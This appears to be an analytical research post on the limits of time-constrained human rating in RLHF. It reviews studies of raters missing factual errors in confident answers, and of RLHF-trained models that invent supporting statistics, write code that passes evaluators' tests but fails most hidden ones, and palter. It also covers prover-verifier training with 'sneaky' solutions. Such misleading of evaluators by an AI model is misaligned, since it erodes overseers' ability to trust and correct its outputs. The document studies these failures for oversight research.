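WebGPT's raters could check more than two claims because they only had to decide whether an extract supported each claim, not whether the claim was true.

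The number of claims checked limits how often the rater can make the right choice. Suppose that the two answers are equally good except that one contains a single false claim. The rater checks k of the 20 claims at random, rejects the faulty answer if the false claim is among them, and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(right choice) = k/20 + (1 − k/20) / 2

A rater who checks two claims has a 55% chance of choosing correctly, rising to 62.5% with five checks and 92.5% with seventeen. At three minutes per claim, a rater can finish only three checks in a ten-minute comparison, which is only slightly better than guessing for this error.

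A sensible rater would choose claims deliberately, perhaps checking only those that directly answer the question, which made up a quarter of the claims in the study by Niwa and colleagues. That would be five of the twenty, which would take 15 minutes, still more than any of the three budgets. These claims were wrong about as often as the rest (22% of those the annotators could decide), so the rater would miss most of the errors but catch the ones that matter most. For example, one answer in the dataset opened by stating that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, when the service is free.

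The other option is to check whatever looks doubtful. This works well if false claims look doubtful, but they often don't.

### Errors in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments on what crowdworkers notice. In the first, they collected 900 texts that summarized news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Some were generated by four language models and others were written by people. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and a separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked.

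The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. This could mean that raters missed these errors, or that they noticed them and did not mind much.

The second experiment helps separate these explanations. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to change their tone, such as responding "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or sounding cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the resulting 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

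The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Long words and technical terms did not significantly affect how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

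Inattention alone does not explain these results. In the first experiment, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different prompt, and the crowdworkers gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also rated misplaced answers as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced how they rated its factuality.

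Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues caution that good answers may sound more assertive. They did not vary how much time raters had, so their results don't show how many more errors raters would have found with extra time. The "true" error rates are also the researchers' own judgments, and they knew what they were looking for.

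The outputs came from 2023 models, which made mistakes that current models would often avoid. One recipe for sloe gin described sloes as "prune plums", but they are the fruit of the blackthorn. The sentence reads as fluently as the rest of the recipe, so a rater unfamiliar with sloes has no reason to look it up.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model, makes the model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They gave raters explicit time limits and compared their judgments with known correct answers.

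In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. In the second task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

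The time limits applied only to these evaluators, and the feedback used in training came from elsewhere. For the stories, one reward model learned from judgments people had made without a time limit, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the model earned a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that students had written in a pilot study. The experiment therefore measures what people miss under time pressure but doesn't test what a model learns from hurried raters.

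| Task and training signal | Wrong decisions, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, untimed judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but the evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

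The "before" figures are already poor. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50% wrong decisions, and the evaluators of stories did only 7 to 9 points better. The average story had about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words:

3,750 / 238 = 15.8 minutes

In three minutes, an average reader covers less than a fifth of the story. The evaluators used the full three minutes, so most had to search for a relevant passage or rely on the model's argument. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made them up.

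The students spent an average of 540 seconds on each program the model wrote before RLHF and 558 seconds on each one it wrote after, close to the 600-second limit. They also wrote slightly more tests for the later programs, so reduced effort does not explain why they made more mistakes. Faulty programs from the earlier model usually failed the first test a student wrote. Some from the later model passed all three to five of the student's tests, and their code was harder to read. In one published example, the later program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to see.

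In a later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the training setup caused much of the effect. The code cut each story so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all, so a model trained this way could learn only to make its answers sound right.

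They repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full stories, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original problem did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the original result looks fragile.

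Chandna and colleagues report that the first author defended the limited information as part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other aids and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. For the programming task, they note that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited outputs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

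This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters much less for what people can check. However the models came to produce these outputs, the evaluators failed to reject many wrong ones in the three minutes they had for a long story or the ten minutes they had for a program. Even before RLHF, they accepted over 40% of wrong answers about stories and about 30% of wrong programs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

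Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some newer evidence for this. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (statements that are literally true but misleading). These results don't show whether evaluators with more time would have caught the problem.

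### More than an hour per comparison

Patwardhan and colleagues gave GDPval's expert graders far more time than any raters described so far had. GDPval tests language models on work from 44 occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, drawing on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled responses to each task from models and people. The graders could see the original request and any reference files.

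Each comparison took over an hour on average, but monitoring software logged 109 minutes when an expert graded a task for the first time. Later gradings probably took less time because the graders already knew the request and the files, much like raters who read a book passage once for three comparisons.

The professionals estimated that doing the work took 404 minutes on average, so reviewing it took 27% as long. The paper also gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the figure to 19%.

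This kind of care is expensive. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model:

220 tasks × 9 = 1,980 comparisons

At an hour per item, evaluating one model takes about 2,000 hours, more than half the time spent on the whole WebGPT dataset. The total would be lower if graders ranked several versions in one sitting.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so an hour of expert attention does not remove disagreement. OpenAI's earlier raters agreed about as often after spending minutes on very different tasks. When another group of experts reviewed cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings.

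Appearance still seems to influence raters in long reviews. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for its layout and formatting, while GPT-5's strength was accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to inspect its files, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

These models date from 2025, and models can now do much longer tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If reviewing took 19% to 27% as long as doing the work, as in GDPval, a person would need about five to seven hours to review the result of a 27-hour task. This is only an extrapolation from office tasks to tasks that are largely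 software. A program can often review the result instead when a task has a checkable answer, but much of what people ask for has no such answer.

### Do the errors average out?

A common defence of quick judgments is that mistakes cancel out when there are enough of them, as they seem to have done for the Reddit summaries. By the formula used there, if three raters make mistakes independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right in:

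0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of cases

With 25 such raters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Taking a majority vote reduces random errors, but it makes the result less accurate when each rater is wrong more often than right, as can happen when most raters overlook the same problem. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%.

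Reward models behave in the same way because they learn from many comparisons at once. If 60% of raters prefer a false answer to a true one, the formula that turns scores into probabilities fits best when the false answer leads by:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of this lead more precise. It does not turn the lead around.

Raters could be wrong more often than right. In the example with twenty claims, a rater who found no error tossed a coin. Suppose instead that the answer with the false claim sounds more confident, and that the rater picks it unless a check exposes the error. A rater who checks two claims then chooses correctly 10% of the time, and one who checks five does so 25% of the time. The rater has to check more than ten claims to be right more often than wrong, which takes over half an hour at three minutes each. This is a worst case, since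 not every rater prefers a confident answer and not every false answer sounds confident.

The story experiment provides a real example. After RLHF with the reward model based on untimed judgments, evaluators were right only 41.5% of the time. Before RLHF, they accepted 41% of wrong answers, and afterwards 65%. If all wrong answers were equally convincing and the evaluators judged independently, a majority of three would have accepted:

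3 × 0.41² − 2 × 0.41³ = 37% before RLHF

3 × 0.65² − 2 × 0.65³ = 72% after RLHF

Adding evaluators would have helped with the first model and made things worse with the second.

In practice, a dataset contains both kinds of pair, and a respectable average can hide the bad ones. Suppose that raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% of the time on the rest:

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 70%

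The majority of three raters is right on 76% of all pairs, not the 78% that the simple formula gives. Adding more raters per pair raises this toward 80% but no higher, because the majority then gets nearly every pair in the first group right and nearly every pair in the second group wrong.

A different way of combining judgments avoids part of this problem. When Niwa and colleagues merged their three annotators' labels, a verdict with evidence overruled "not enough information", even if two people had chosen the latter. Apply this to three raters who each check 2 of the 20 claims at random. Each has a 10% chance of finding the false claim, so the chance that at least one of them does is:

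1 − 0.9³ = 27%

A majority vote requires two or more raters to find the error, and the chance of that is under 3%. Giving the raters different claims to check would raise the chance that at least one finds it from 27% to 30%. But if one objection is enough, a mistaken one also counts, so that rule works only if raters must show their evidence and somebody can inspect it.

### Preferences that need no checking, and tools that check

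Many choices depend on taste rather than facts, such as preferring a short answer to a long one or a warm tone to a dry one. In MultiPref, raters disagreed more often over the amount of detail than over errors. Fifty seconds is plenty for such choices if the texts are short enough to read in that time, and averaging many people's choices shows what most of them like.

A comparison usually ends in a single choice, which combines the rater's taste with their judgment of accuracy. A rater may pick the more confident answer because they like its style, believe it, or both, and the reward model gets the same label in each case. Separate accuracy scores could help, but the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues let their general impression of an answer influence those scores too.

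Another reply, most convincing for code, is that raters need not do the checking themselves. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used have an average of 34 tests each, which a computer can run without taking up the rater's time. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgment, correctness improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. But somebody had to write the tests beforehand, without a time limit.

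AI checkers are less dependable when they have to find the evidence. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as fact-checkers. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and their scores fell when they had to find the relevant content in longer texts or among several pages. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for the experts' opinions, but it may also miss the same errors they do.

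Developers can also train models to write outputs that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on grade-school maths problems. A model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people found hard to assess in limited time. The researchers then trained a large model against a smaller one that had to judge whether each solution was correct. The large model earned rewards for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions were meant to teach the small model to spot tricks.

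As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped a small model also helped people. The model that wrote clearer solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. The method needs problems with known answers, and outputs for those problems are the easiest to check by other means.

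For factual claims, it may be most useful to have software find the evidence and people judge it. Niwa and colleagues gave two more annotators 50 claims with the passages that the original annotators had relied on. All three sets of labels matched for 94% of the claims. If deciding with the passage in view takes 30 seconds, a rater with ten minutes could cover 17 of the 20 claims in the example instead of 2. WebGPT worked similarly, but the model that wrote the answer also chose the evidence. In the Japanese study, the pages came from a separate search of vetted websites, so the model that wrote the answer could not leave out pages that contradicted its answer.
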